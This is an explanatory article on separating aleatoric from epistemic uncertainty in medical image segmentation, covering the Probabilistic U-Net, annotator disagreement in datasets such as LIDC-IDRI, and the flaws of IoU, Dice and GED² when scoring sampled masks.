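# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in medical image segmentation, and the Probabilistic U-Net

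## Segmentation, expert disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a structure such as a tumour, an organ or a blood vessel. The result is a segmentation mask, a map that assigns each pixel (or voxel, in a 3D scan) to a class such as lesion or background. Radiotherapy planners need masks to decide which tissue to irradiate, and radiologists can use them to measure whether a tumour has grown. Drawing masks by hand takes a long time, so researchers train neural networks to produce them, using scans that human annotators have already segmented.

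Annotators often disagree about where a lesion ends or whether there is one at all. For example, three radiologists may outline a small nodule, a rounded spot in the lung, on one slice of a computed tomography (CT) scan, with outlines that differ by a pixel or two at the edge. A fourth may judge that the spot is not an abnormal lesion and leave the mask blank. Such cases are common in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung scans with marks from four radiologists each. According to *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them.

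A standard segmentation network returns one mask for this nodule. The Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018), returns as many different masks as the user wants. Some should contain the nodule and some should be empty, ideally in the proportions in which radiologists would draw them. The variation among the masks models disagreement between people. It does not measure whether the network has had enough training on similar scans to be trusted. A network can reproduce the disagreement in its training data very well and still fail on scans from another hospital's machine.

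### From scan to mask: the U-Net

A computer stores the mask for an image of 180 by 180 pixels as a grid of 32,400 numbers, with 1 for lesion and 0 for background. The blank mask is all zeros, but it is still a complete mask because each zero records a judgement that the pixel is background.

Most networks that produce such grids from medical scans descend from the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox described in *U-Net* (2015) and tested on microscope images of cells and neurons. *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* (Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as the default choice in medicine. It appealed partly because it needed few examples. On one set of cell images, with only 35 partly annotated for training, its masks overlapped the human ones by 92% on average, compared with 83% for the next best method.

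The network has two halves, drawn as the two sides of a letter U. The first half, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages. At each stage, two convolutions (three-by-three-pixel filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns) compute a new set of feature maps. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block, which halves the width and height, while the number of feature maps doubles. After four rounds, each position in the grid summarises a wide patch of the scan. This provides enough context to distinguish a nodule from a blood vessel in cross-section, but the grid is too coarse to locate edges precisely.

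The decoder, the second half of the U-Net, enlarges the grid again in stages. Enlarging cannot recover the exact positions lost in pooling, so the U-Net uses skip connections. At each stage, a skip connection copies the encoder's feature map of the same resolution and stacks it on the decoder's own. The next convolutions then use both the wide context and the fine detail.

A last convolution turns the 64 features at each pixel into one number per class, the activation, and the softmax function turns the activations into probabilities. For class *k* with activation *a*ₖ,

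p(k) = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. If lesion and background have equal activations, both get 0.5. If the activation for lesion is higher by 1.1, lesion gets 0.75.

Training adjusts the filters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which at each pixel is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's label. Suppose the training data contain all four masks of the nodule. At a pixel in its core, three annotators chose lesion and one chose background, so the average loss is −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p), where p is the network's probability of lesion. This is smallest at p = 0.75. Training therefore pushes a plain U-Net towards outputting the share of annotators who would mark each pixel. But as Valiuddin and colleagues warn, the softmax values of modern networks rarely match true frequencies, so anyone reading them as probabilities has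 to check them against data first.

The usual last step discards the disagreement anyway, because the software creates the mask by assigning each pixel to its most probable class. A pixel with a lesion probability of 0.75 gets the same label as it would if all four radiologists had marked it as lesion.

### Measuring overlap: IoU and Dice

Two scores dominate the comparison of one mask with another. Let A and B be the sets of lesion pixels in the two masks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the pixels they share by the pixels in either:

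IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice divides twice the shared pixels by the sum of the two sizes:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. If one radiologist marks 100 pixels, another marks 120, and they share 90, then IoU is 90/130, or 0.69, and Dice is 180/220, or 0.82. Dice is never the lower of the two, so a Dice score in one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU score in another. Each can be computed from the other (IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice)), so quoting both adds nothing. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations from 73 specialists in biomedical image analysis, treats the choice between them as mostly a matter of preference.

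The same overlap score can reflect very different boundary disagreements in large and small structures. At half a millimetre per pixel, a round nodule 3 mm wide is six pixels across. If one annotator draws its edge one pixel tighter all the way round, the IoU between the two masks falls to about 0.44. The same one-pixel difference on a 30 mm mass leaves an IoU of about 0.93. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues list this sensitivity to size among the faults of overlap scores in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023). They also show two predictions with plainly different boundaries and the same Dice score. *Metrics reloaded* therefore recommends adding a score that measures the boundary, and it does not recommend overlap scores by default where the structures are consistently small and the reference masks may be noisy, as with many lung nodules.

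Empty masks are the other difficulty. The IoU between any of the three outlines and the blank mask is 0, whether the outlined spot covers ten pixels or a thousand. For two blank masks, both formulas give zero divided by zero, so someone has to choose a score for this case of perfect agreement.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains for a given image and labelling process, however many training examples are added. The split over the nodule is aleatoric if radiologists really do divide three to one on spots that look like it. More annotated scans would let a network estimate the 0.75 more exactly, but they would not move it towards 0 or 1.

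Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more suitable training data would reduce it. A network trained only on images of adult chests has high epistemic uncertainty on an image of a child's chest, even where every radiologist would draw the same outline.

Kendall and Gal brought this pair of terms into deep learning for images with *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). In one experiment, they trained a segmentation network on a quarter, a half and all of a set of street scenes. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36 (in thousandths), while the aleatoric measure showed no clear trend, going from 0.106 to 0.156 to 0.111. They then gave the network trained on the full set pictures of indoor rooms, which it had never seen in training. Epistemic uncertainty rose almost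 ninefold, to 11.8, as the definition predicts. The aleatoric measure also more than doubled, to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar examples. It did stay level in their other task, estimating distances. Uncertainty measures computed from a real network may therefore not follow the definitions.

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only relative to the information available. Kohl and colleagues point out that a lesion can be clearly visible on a CT scan that does not reveal whether it is cancer. A biopsy can settle that, and a second scan some months later may show whether the lesion has grown. Both provide more information about this patient rather than more training examples. A network given both scans would be solving a different problem, with less aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal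 similarly concede on their conference poster that increased sensor precision can explain aleatoric uncertainty away.

### Splitting the uncertainty at one pixel

To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers mostly use entropy. For a pixel with probability p of being lesion, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at p = 0.5. One network gives one value of p and therefore one entropy, with no indication of where the uncertainty comes from. The split needs several networks. The simplest source is an ensemble: several networks that learn the same task separately, each from its own random starting weights. If M networks give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

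total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part is the difference between the two. It is never negative, because averaging the predictions cannot bring the entropy below their average entropy.

Two pixels show what the formula does with four networks.

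| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of lesion from each network | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Epistemic | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same for both pixels, so an uncertainty map (an image that shows the uncertainty at every pixel) based only on total uncertainty would show them as equally bright. At pixel A, all four networks give the two labels about equal probability. At pixel B, each network's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but two of the four must be wrong. More training scans of the right sort should help at B but not at A, where a second opinion or another examination of the patient would be more useful.

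Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues worked out this split for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). They identify the leftover term as the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is how much we would learn about which network is right if we saw the true label. The true label would show that one pair of networks is wrong at pixel B, but it would not favour any of the networks at pixel A. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to a 1965 work by Ash on information theory.

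Papers on segmentation often credit the entropy formula to Kendall and Gal, but Kendall and Gal's equation splits the variance of a prediction. Depeweg and colleagues give both versions, which produce similar results when a label is either 0 or 1. The total variance is 0.25 at both pixels. All of it is aleatoric at A, while at B about 0.01 is aleatoric and 0.24 is epistemic.

An epistemic value of zero means only that these four networks agree, and they could all be wrong. If all four learned the same wrong shortcut and output 0.99 on a scan from an unfamiliar machine, the formula would return 0.08 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, despite the error. The aleatoric term is also an estimate, since it averages what the networks have learned about ambiguity. Experiments are needed to show whether the two terms measure separate things in practice, and Christensen, Dahl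 and colleagues report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) that they are often entangled.

### Why a probability for every pixel is not enough

The discussion so far has treated one pixel at a time. A U-Net outputs a grid of marginal probabilities, each the chance that one pixel is lesion, regardless of how its neighbours are labelled. A joint probability is the chance of a whole mask. Many joint distributions can have the same marginals, so the grid does not determine which masks the annotators would draw.

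Suppose that a region of 100 pixels is either all lesion or all healthy, and that annotators are evenly split between the two. There are then two possible masks, each with probability 0.5. The marginal probability of lesion is 0.5 at every pixel, so a perfectly trained U-Net would output 0.5 throughout the region. Sampling a mask from that output by tossing a separate coin for each pixel produces random speckle, with about half the pixels marked as lesion, which no expert would draw. The chance that the 100 tosses produce either of the two possible masks is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰.

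The error also affects what a clinic computes from the masks. The speckled masks have areas of around 50 pixels, rarely below 40 or above 60, so a clinic would infer a medium-sized lesion with a modest margin of error. The annotators' masks, however, have areas of either 0 or 100 pixels. Adding up the entropy over the pixels gives 100 bits, but the real uncertainty is only 1 bit because the annotators disagree on a single yes-or-no question.

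Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues ran almost this experiment in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020). Their image was a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely masks. The first seven pixels were always on, the last seven always off, and the middle seven either all on or all off. They fitted one model that treated the randomness at each pixel as independent and another that allowed pixels to vary together. The independent model learned the correct average and located the uncertain pixels, but its samples were noisy in the middle. The average log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the true masks, was −4.87 for the independent model and −0.93 for the correlated one. The independent model did about as well as any such model could, since treating the middle pixels as seven separate coin tosses gives at best 7 × ln(1/2), or −4.85. Treating them as a single toss gives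 −0.69.

More data or longer training would not have helped, because the fault is in the form of the output. The cross-entropy loss treats pixels as independent given the image, so the probability of a mask is the product of its pixel probabilities. An ensemble of ordinary U-Nets does not solve the problem either. Taking the likelier class at each pixel can give a coherent mask from each member, but all the members learn from the same annotations and tend towards the same probability of 0.75 over the nodule, so they may all draw it and never return the blank mask. Kohl and colleagues object that an ensemble's masks are consistent but not necessarily diverse, and that its members typically miss the rare variants.

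The remedy is to sample the mask jointly, with one random choice that all the pixels share. In the 100-pixel region, a single coin toss could decide between a full mask and an empty one. The Probabilistic U-Net replaces the coin with a latent variable, a short vector of random numbers (six in the experiments of Kohl and colleagues) that the network combines with its features at every pixel. Each draw of the vector gives one mask. About a quarter of the draws should leave the nodule unmarked, and the rest should outline it, a little tighter or looser each time. A doctor who knows more about the patient can then choose among whole masks, and a program that measures volume can process each mask separately and report 0 or 100 where those are the real possibilities.

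Averaging many sampled masks gives the probability at each pixel, so the entropy split still applies if the averaging is done in the right order. Masks sampled from the same network differ because of the ambiguity it has learned, so that difference is aleatoric. With an ensemble, the masks should therefore be averaged within each network before the networks are compared, as Christensen and colleagues do. If each sampled mask is instead treated as the output of a separate network, the formula counts the radiologists' disagreement about the nodule as epistemic, wrongly implying that more training scans should reduce it.

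## Deciding what disagreement between annotators means

When three radiologists outline a nodule and a fourth leaves the mask blank, the fourth may have overlooked the nodule. A Probabilistic U-Net trained on many such cases would then learn to leave real nodules out of about a quarter of its samples. Before choosing a model, developers have to decide whether such a blank mask is a second reasonable answer or a mistake.

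### One true boundary or many valid masks

In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) assume that each scan has a single correct mask, which nobody has seen, and that each annotator draws a noisy version of it, shaped by personal habits and skill. They argue that the physical object in the scan has only one true boundary, and that competing versions of it come from human interpretation. They therefore try to estimate how each annotator errs and recover the correct mask. STAPLE, a widely used algorithm that weights annotators by their estimated reliability, also assumes a single correct mask.

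This view suits radiotherapy, where the dose has to fall on the actual tumour, however much opinions about it vary. It also accounts for how often specialists make mistakes. The LIDC-IDRI team checked its finished marks against a list of likely errors and sent 449 of the 1,018 scans back to at least one radiologist. The radiologist had meant to place the mark in question in only 25 of those scans. A network that treats every mask as valid will learn any mistakes that remain.

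Kohl and colleagues instead treat each expert's mask as a draw from a distribution of plausible masks, and they train the network to reproduce that distribution. The best argument for this is that the network receives only the scan, which may not show where the boundary is. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lesion that gradually infiltrates the surrounding tissue, leaving a fuzzy edge. Sometimes there is no correct answer to recover. The LIDC-IDRI group deliberately left "nodule" undefined because it suspected that the word covers a spectrum of abnormalities. It concluded that when different radiologists categorize the same lesion, any combination of its categories could be reasonable.

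Zhang and colleagues concede much of this. They call the single truth a simplifying assumption and write that "the reality lies somewhere between", with some variation intrinsic and some due to human imperfection. Their test on LIDC-IDRI can't settle the matter because they had no independent truth to score against. They made a reference mask by fusing the radiologists' masks with STAPLE, a method that assumes one truth exists.

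Much of the dispute goes away once the purpose of the segmentation is specified. Someone who wants to locate a tumour needs the best estimate of its boundary, while someone who wants to predict what a panel of radiologists would draw needs the panel's masks, including their mistakes. Problems arise when a developer trains a model to predict the panel's masks and a clinic treats its output as an estimate of where the tumour is.

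### Where disagreement comes from

Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, write an annotator's mask A as a function of three things:

A = f(C, b, ε)

Here C is the true mask, b is the annotator's bias on that image, and ε is random error in finding and drawing the edge. In this model, ambiguity, labelling style and differences in skill all contribute to b. Someone building a segmentation system needs to separate these sources because their remedies differ. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) gives the same reason for separating image ambiguity from imperfect labelling.

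**Ambiguity** is the likely cause if careful annotators with the same instructions still disagree after a second look, and if they disagree most where the scan is least clear. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tests the second condition on 48 magnetic resonance images of the prostate. The band between the innermost and outermost outlines was up to 80% wider than average on one side of the organ, and the texture there suggested that the edge was hard to see. This is only a correlation, but random slips of the hand should not be concentrated on one side.

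Annotation error shows up in repeat readings and adjudication. An annotator who overlooked a nodule will often mark it on a second reading some weeks later, or when a colleague points to it. Repeat readings also give a baseline for judging disagreement between people. For multiple sclerosis lesions, Zhang and colleagues cite variation of roughly 10% by volume, both between annotators and within one annotator's work. If people differ from themselves as much as from their colleagues, stable personal habits explain little of the disagreement. Neither check isolates error, though, because hesitation over a fuzzy edge also produces two different outlines, and an annotator in adjudication may give way to the majority without having been wrong.

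**Annotator style** persists across repeat readings, since someone who draws large outlines will do so again. The evidence for it is that one person's masks are consistently larger or smaller than their colleagues' on the same scans. Finding this requires a record of who drew which mask.

**Differing instructions** can look the same as differences in annotators' style, especially when each hospital trains its own annotators. Only the written protocols can show that one group was told to include something that another left out. In a footnote, Kohl and colleagues draw a related distinction between ambiguous evidence and poorly defined classes, such as "desk" as opposed to "table", but say their work does not require it. The distinction matters to model builders who are still collecting labels, because a clearer definition can remove disagreement about a poorly defined class without a better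 scan.

Pathology, the examination of the tissue itself, is the one check that does not depend on another opinion about the same image. It can show what a lesion is and, if a surgeon removes it whole, how far it extends. But it helps only if it tests what the annotators were asked to judge. The LIDC-IDRI radiologists were told to mark nodules whether or not they looked like cancer, so a benign biopsy would not make an outline wrong. Their task therefore differs slightly from the usual motivating example for the Probabilistic U-Net, a visible lesion that may or may not be cancer, even though Kohl and colleagues trained the model on their masks.

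### Why the masks alone cannot identify the cause

Suppose three of the four radiologists outline a nodule and the fourth leaves the mask blank. Two different explanations could account for these masks. The first is that the scan is ambiguous, so that three quarters of the valid masks for such a scan contain the nodule, and each radiologist draws a valid one. The second is that the nodule is certainly there, but radiologists overlook a spot this faint one time in four.

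A little algebra shows why more data of the same sort would not help. Let p be the share of valid masks that contain the nodule, which on the single-truth view is always 0 or 1. Let h be the chance that an annotator outlines a nodule that belongs in the mask, and f the chance that an annotator outlines something that does not. The share of annotators who draw an outline is then

q = h p + f (1 − p)

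| History | p | h | f | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scan, no errors | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Real nodule, missed one time in four | 1 | 0.75 | any | 0.75 |
| Blood vessel that fools three in four | 0 | any | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only q can be estimated from the masks. Masks from a thousand more annotators would pin down the 0.75 very precisely but would still be consistent with all three rows. The correct output differs for each row, with a blank mask in a quarter of the samples, in none of them, or in all of them.

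Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. It arises in Zhang and colleagues' model, which combines an estimate of the true mask with estimated error rates for each annotator. Many combinations of the two fit the annotators' masks perfectly. To pick one, they assume a single truth and add a term to the training loss that pushes the model to attribute as much of the disagreement as possible to annotator error. For the nodule, this rules out the first row of the table before training begins. They suggest that outside information, such as each annotator's years of experience or a small reference set of carefully curated masks, could separate intrinsic variation from human error.

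With only one mask per image, even q cannot be estimated for any single scan. If one annotator's masks are larger than another's, the first annotator's patients may have had larger lesions. Czolbe and colleagues use photographs of skin lesions as their example of an unambiguous task because, they say, the boundary is clearly visible. They may well be right, but their skin dataset has only one mask per photograph, so the labels could not have revealed disagreement between annotators.

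A bias that all the annotators share is even harder to find, because it doesn't make them disagree. Kumar, Seelamantula and colleagues (2023), in *Chákṣu*, describe a case from REFUGE, an earlier collection of retinal photographs. Seven glaucoma specialists outlined structures in the eye with tilted ellipses. They could have agreed perfectly and still have missed every irregularity in the true edges, and an algorithm that fits ellipses would have scored unfairly well.

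Data preparation can add a shared bias too. In LIDC-IDRI, the radiologist's line runs just outside the nodule, so the pixels on the line are not lesion. If a programmer fills the shape and includes the line, a nodule six pixels across becomes eight pixels across, and the mask's IoU with the correct one is only 0.56. The error enlarges every outlined mask, so comparing the masks with one another would give little hint of it.

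### What the LIDC-IDRI masks record

Papers on the Probabilistic U-Net and its successors rely heavily on LIDC-IDRI, so it matters how its masks were made. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* describes 1,018 CT scans from 1,010 patients. Twelve radiologists at five institutions took part, and four from four different institutions read each scan.

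Four radiologists read each scan twice. In the first reading, each worked alone and sorted lesions into nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm. They outlined the lesions in the first category and marked the rest with a single point. In the second reading, each radiologist saw the other three's anonymised marks and could keep, change or delete their own marks or add new ones, but they did not have to agree. The database contains only the final marks, so its users cannot count how many of the lesions left unmarked in the first reading were oversights.

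The second reading makes the remaining disagreement more likely to reflect differences of opinion. Of the 2,669 lesions with any outline, 777 have an outline from only one radiologist. The other three had to inspect that mark, so the group presumes that they chose not to outline the lesion. When three radiologists had outlined a lesion and the fourth had not marked it at all, the error check also required the fourth to correct or confirm the omission. But because the four radiologists had seen each other's marks, their masks are not independent and may vary less than those of radiologists who work alone.

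Most researchers follow Kohl and colleagues in cutting out small two-dimensional images around positions where at least one radiologist drew an outline, rather than using the whole scans. Czolbe and colleagues found that on average 50% of the masks in these crops are blank. Christensen and colleagues likewise report that disagreement about whether a nodule is present outweighs disagreement about its edge.

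A mask can be blank even when the radiologist saw a nodule. The radiologist may have judged the nodule to be smaller than 3 mm and marked it with a point, which is lost when software converts outlines to masks. All four radiologists called 1,547 of the 2,669 lesions a nodule of either size, but all four outlined only 928. In the other 619, at least one radiologist judged the nodule too small to outline. These make up more than a third of the 1,741 lesions without four outlines, and their blank masks come from measurements near the protocol's 3 mm threshold. Their share of the blank masks in the crops is probably lower, because small lesions appear on few slices.

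Cutting a scan into slices also creates blank annotations. The database paper shows a lesion that all four radiologists outlined on one slice but only two outlined on the next. The radiologists agreed that the lesion was there but disagreed about how far up or down it extended. In a two-dimensional crop of the second slice, they seem to disagree about whether there is a lesion at all.

The crops also leave out every place where all four masks would be blank, so a network trained on them never has to learn what undisputed healthy lung looks like. Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that the cropped task is not directly clinically relevant in isolation. They use 12,870 crops, while Christensen and colleagues use 15,096, so two papers that both report results on LIDC may have tested on different images.

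Finally, the collection is of little use for finding the causes of disagreement. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts it, warns that the first radiologist in one file is not necessarily the first in another. This rules out studies of individual style. It also weakens experiments, such as those by Zhang and colleagues, that fit four annotator models to masks drawn by twelve people. Only 268 of the scans have diagnoses. Some of these diagnoses are based on two years of stable images rather than on tissue, and the group did not match them to individual nodules.

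### Newer collections and the reporting gap

Two newer collections shift the question from presence towards boundaries.

| | LIDC-IDRI | MMIS NPC-170 | Chákṣu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,018 CT scans of the chest | 170 magnetic resonance scans of the head and neck | 1,345 photographs of the retina |
| Structure | Lung nodules | Tumours of the nasopharynx, behind the nose | Optic disc and optic cup |
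| Annotators per image | 4, from a pool of 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Is presence in dispute? | Often | On some slices | No |

In NPC-170, four senior radiologists independently outlined the tumour for radiotherapy planning. The patients already had a cancer diagnosis, so the radiologists had to decide how far the tumour reached. Christensen and colleagues could obtain 120 of the 170 scans, which gave them 2,260 slices with at least one outline.

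The photographs in Chákṣu show the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow within it. Doctors use the ratio of cup to disc to look for glaucoma, so a small shift in either outline can matter. Kumar and colleagues had five ophthalmologists draw free-form curves, to avoid the bias that ellipses introduce. They publish every individual outline, four fused versions, and each expert's verdict on whether the eye has glaucoma. The photographs come from three makes of camera, so a model can also be tested on a camera it wasn't trained on.

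Other collections with several masks per image show that disagreement depends heavily on the structure being marked. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* measures the disputed area, meaning the pixels that some but not all annotators marked, as a share of all marked pixels. On a different set of retinal photographs, six ophthalmologists disputed 17% of the disc and 54% of the cup. The cup's figure is inflated because the cup is smaller, but if both structures are roughly round, the disputed band is also about twice as wide for the cup as for the disc. The paper suggests that annotators may not have zoomed in for the cup. The cup's edge may also be harder to see, and the masks don't show which explanation is right. Comparisons between collections also need to account for the number of annotators, because adding one can enlarge the disputed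 area but never shrink it.

For the whole prostate, the disputed area was 20%, which on a round organ of average size corresponds to a band about 12 pixels wide around a shape 237 pixels across. Zepf and colleagues attributed the variation in prostate images from the same challenge to random drawing error. If so, the average mask is a good estimate of the true edge, and the spread around it gives little information about the patient. They trained several models on 45 images and tested them on seven. The probabilities from a plain U-Net matched the annotators' uncertainty about as well as a Stochastic Segmentation Network did, while the Probabilistic U-Net tended to show more variation than the annotators did.

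The band on the prostate is lopsided, so the disagreement there is probably not purely random error. Zepf and colleagues' advice to examine the disagreement before choosing a model still seems sound, because having several masks per image is not a sufficient reason to train a model that samples masks. A plain U-Net may be enough when the masks differ only by small shifts around a single shape, unless someone needs the spread in volume, which cannot be calculated from separate pixel probabilities.

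Most builders cannot make this check with the data they download. The same paper on variability surveyed the 18 segmentation challenges at the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing. All 18 supplied one mask per image. At least 16 had divided the images among several annotators, yet only six of those 16 quantified the variation between annotators in any way. One of the six gave only a range of 5–30% for how much volumes could differ. A model's "errors" on such a test set may only be differences in style between annotators.

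### Which labels to collect

For an organ with a clear edge, when the goal is to measure its true extent, one careful mask per image is usually enough, and the budget is better spent on more patients. A small subset should still have masks from several annotators, to show the size below which errors don't matter. Another subset needs adjudicated masks or, where possible, pathology matched to the individual lesion, because annotators who all share a bias can't detect it by comparing their masks.

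A system meant to reproduce the range of expert opinion needs several masks per image from annotators who work independently under one written protocol. The annotators should resemble the doctors whose opinions the system will represent. If a second reading follows, the first-round masks are worth keeping because the changes between rounds show how many blank masks were oversights. Annotators should also give a reason for each blank mask: not a lesion, too small to outline, or impossible to judge.

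Four masks are too few to show reliably what share of radiologists would outline a spot. If 75% would, exactly three of four independent readers outline it only 42% of the time. All four do in 32% of cases, and two do in 21%. During training, a network can average over many similar scans, so extra annotators are most valuable on the test images, where the proportions among the sampled masks have to be checked for each scan.

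Separating annotators' styles from ambiguity in the scans requires files that identify each annotator by the same code across scans, and annotators who have segmented many of the same scans. *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the annotator's identity as an input and has separate latent variables for annotators' preferences and ambiguity in the scan. Having each annotator re-segment a few dozen scans some weeks later, without seeing the first attempt, would show how much of an apparent style is stable.

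## Choosing how sampled masks will be scored

Developers usually score a segmentation network by its overlap with one reference mask, which penalises a model for reproducing disagreement between annotators. Suppose that three annotators draw the same outline around a nodule and a fourth leaves the mask blank. A network that always returns the outline has an IoU of 1 with the majority's mask, while one that matches the annotators by leaving a quarter of its samples blank averages 0.75. Picking the reference at random from the four masks does not help. If two blank masks count as an IoU of 1, the first network then averages 0.75 and the second 0.625. To score a sampling model fairly, developers have to compare the whole set of samples with the whole set of annotators' masks.

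### Generalized energy distance

Kohl and colleagues scored the Probabilistic U-Net by the squared generalized energy distance, or GED², which later papers widely adopted. It needs only a distance d between two masks. They chose d = 1 − IoU, which is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks that share no pixels. If S and S' are independent samples from the model, and Y and Y' are independent draws from the annotators' masks, then

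GED² = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S')] − E[d(Y, Y')]

where E means the average over pairs. The first term measures how far the samples lie from the annotators' masks. The other two subtract the spread within each set, since two random masks will usually differ even if the model is perfect. The score is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and lower is better.

Kohl and colleagues set the distance between two blank masks to 0, which makes agreement on absence count as a success. With that convention, the nodule gives these scores for three models that draw the outline perfectly but differ in how often they leave it out:

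| Blank samples | 2E[d(S, Y)] | E[d(S, S')] | E[d(Y, Y')] | GED² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The models in the first and last rows get the same score for opposite errors. More generally, if there are only two possible masks, and the model draws one of them with frequency a while the annotators draw it with frequency b, the formula reduces to

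GED² = 2d(a − b)²

and the square removes the sign of the error. A clinic would care about the sign. A model that never leaves the nodule out conceals that a quarter of radiologists would not have marked it, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A model that leaves it out half the time makes a real cancer easier to dismiss.

*PULASki* (2023) similarly argues that GED² does not show whether the predictions vary in the way the annotations do. It adds Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several annotators. It is simpler to report the terms of GED² separately, as *Generalized Probabilistic U-Net for medical image segementation* (2022) does. In the table, the annotators' diversity is 0.375, so a model with a sample diversity of 0 varies too little and one with 0.5 varies too much. Matching the annotators' diversity can still be misleading, because a model with 75% blank samples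 also has a diversity of 0.375. Developers should report the share of blank samples too.

### How scattered errors lower the score

GED² can also favour variety over accuracy. Suppose all four annotators draw the same outline, and a model marks the same wrong spot every time. Its samples never overlap the outline and never differ from one another, so it scores 2, the worst possible. A second model that marks a different wrong spot each time is just as inaccurate, but the average distance between its samples approaches 1, which lowers its score to about 1. A third model that always returns the same mask, with an IoU of 0.5 with the annotators' outline, also scores 1.

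Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this fault in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities*, writing that the score "unduly rewards sample diversity" when samples match the annotations poorly. *Improving Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Annotated Medical Image Segmentation with Normalizing Flows* (2021) and *Tyche* (2024) repeat the warning. A replacement score can have the same weakness. In *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge*, Baru, Dadi and colleagues (2025) propose a Diversity Divergence Index, computed from the Dice scores between samples and annotators' masks. They treat higher values as better, but the index has no target for how much variation is right.

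### Why blank masks dominate

The formula 2d(a − b)² also explains why GED² on LIDC-IDRI mostly measures whether a model predicts blank masks at the right rate. An outline and a blank mask are at distance 1, whereas two outlines with an IoU of 0.8 are at distance 0.2. The same error in proportions therefore adds five times as much to GED² when it is between an outline and a blank mask as when it is between those two outlines.

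Zepf and colleagues tested the consequences by splitting the score into a detection version and a boundary version. The detection version sets the distance between two masks to 0 if both are blank or both contain a lesion, and to 1 otherwise. The boundary version drops blank masks from both sets and applies the usual distance to the rest. On 1,980 test images, a different model came first on each of the detection, boundary and combined scores, and detection seemed to dominate the combined ranking. *Effect of latent space distribution on the segmentation of images* (2023) instead breaks the average down by how many of the four annotators marked a lesion in each slice.

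Scores also depend on how pairs of blank masks are handled. *Improving Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Annotated Medical Image Segmentation with Normalizing Flows* reports that earlier work excluded these pairs from the average, and compares that practice with giving them a perfect score. Excluding them would break the tie between the models in the table. The model that always includes the nodule would get 0.10 and the one that omits it half the time would get 0.08, a small advantage for the model that misses nodules.

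### Too few samples and too few annotators

Developers estimate GED² from a few samples. The estimator that Kohl and colleagues used also pairs each sample with itself, at distance 0, which understates the diversity of the samples and raises the score by E[d(S, S')]/n for n samples. A perfect model of the nodule would score 0.375 from one sample, 0.094 from four and 0.023 from sixteen.

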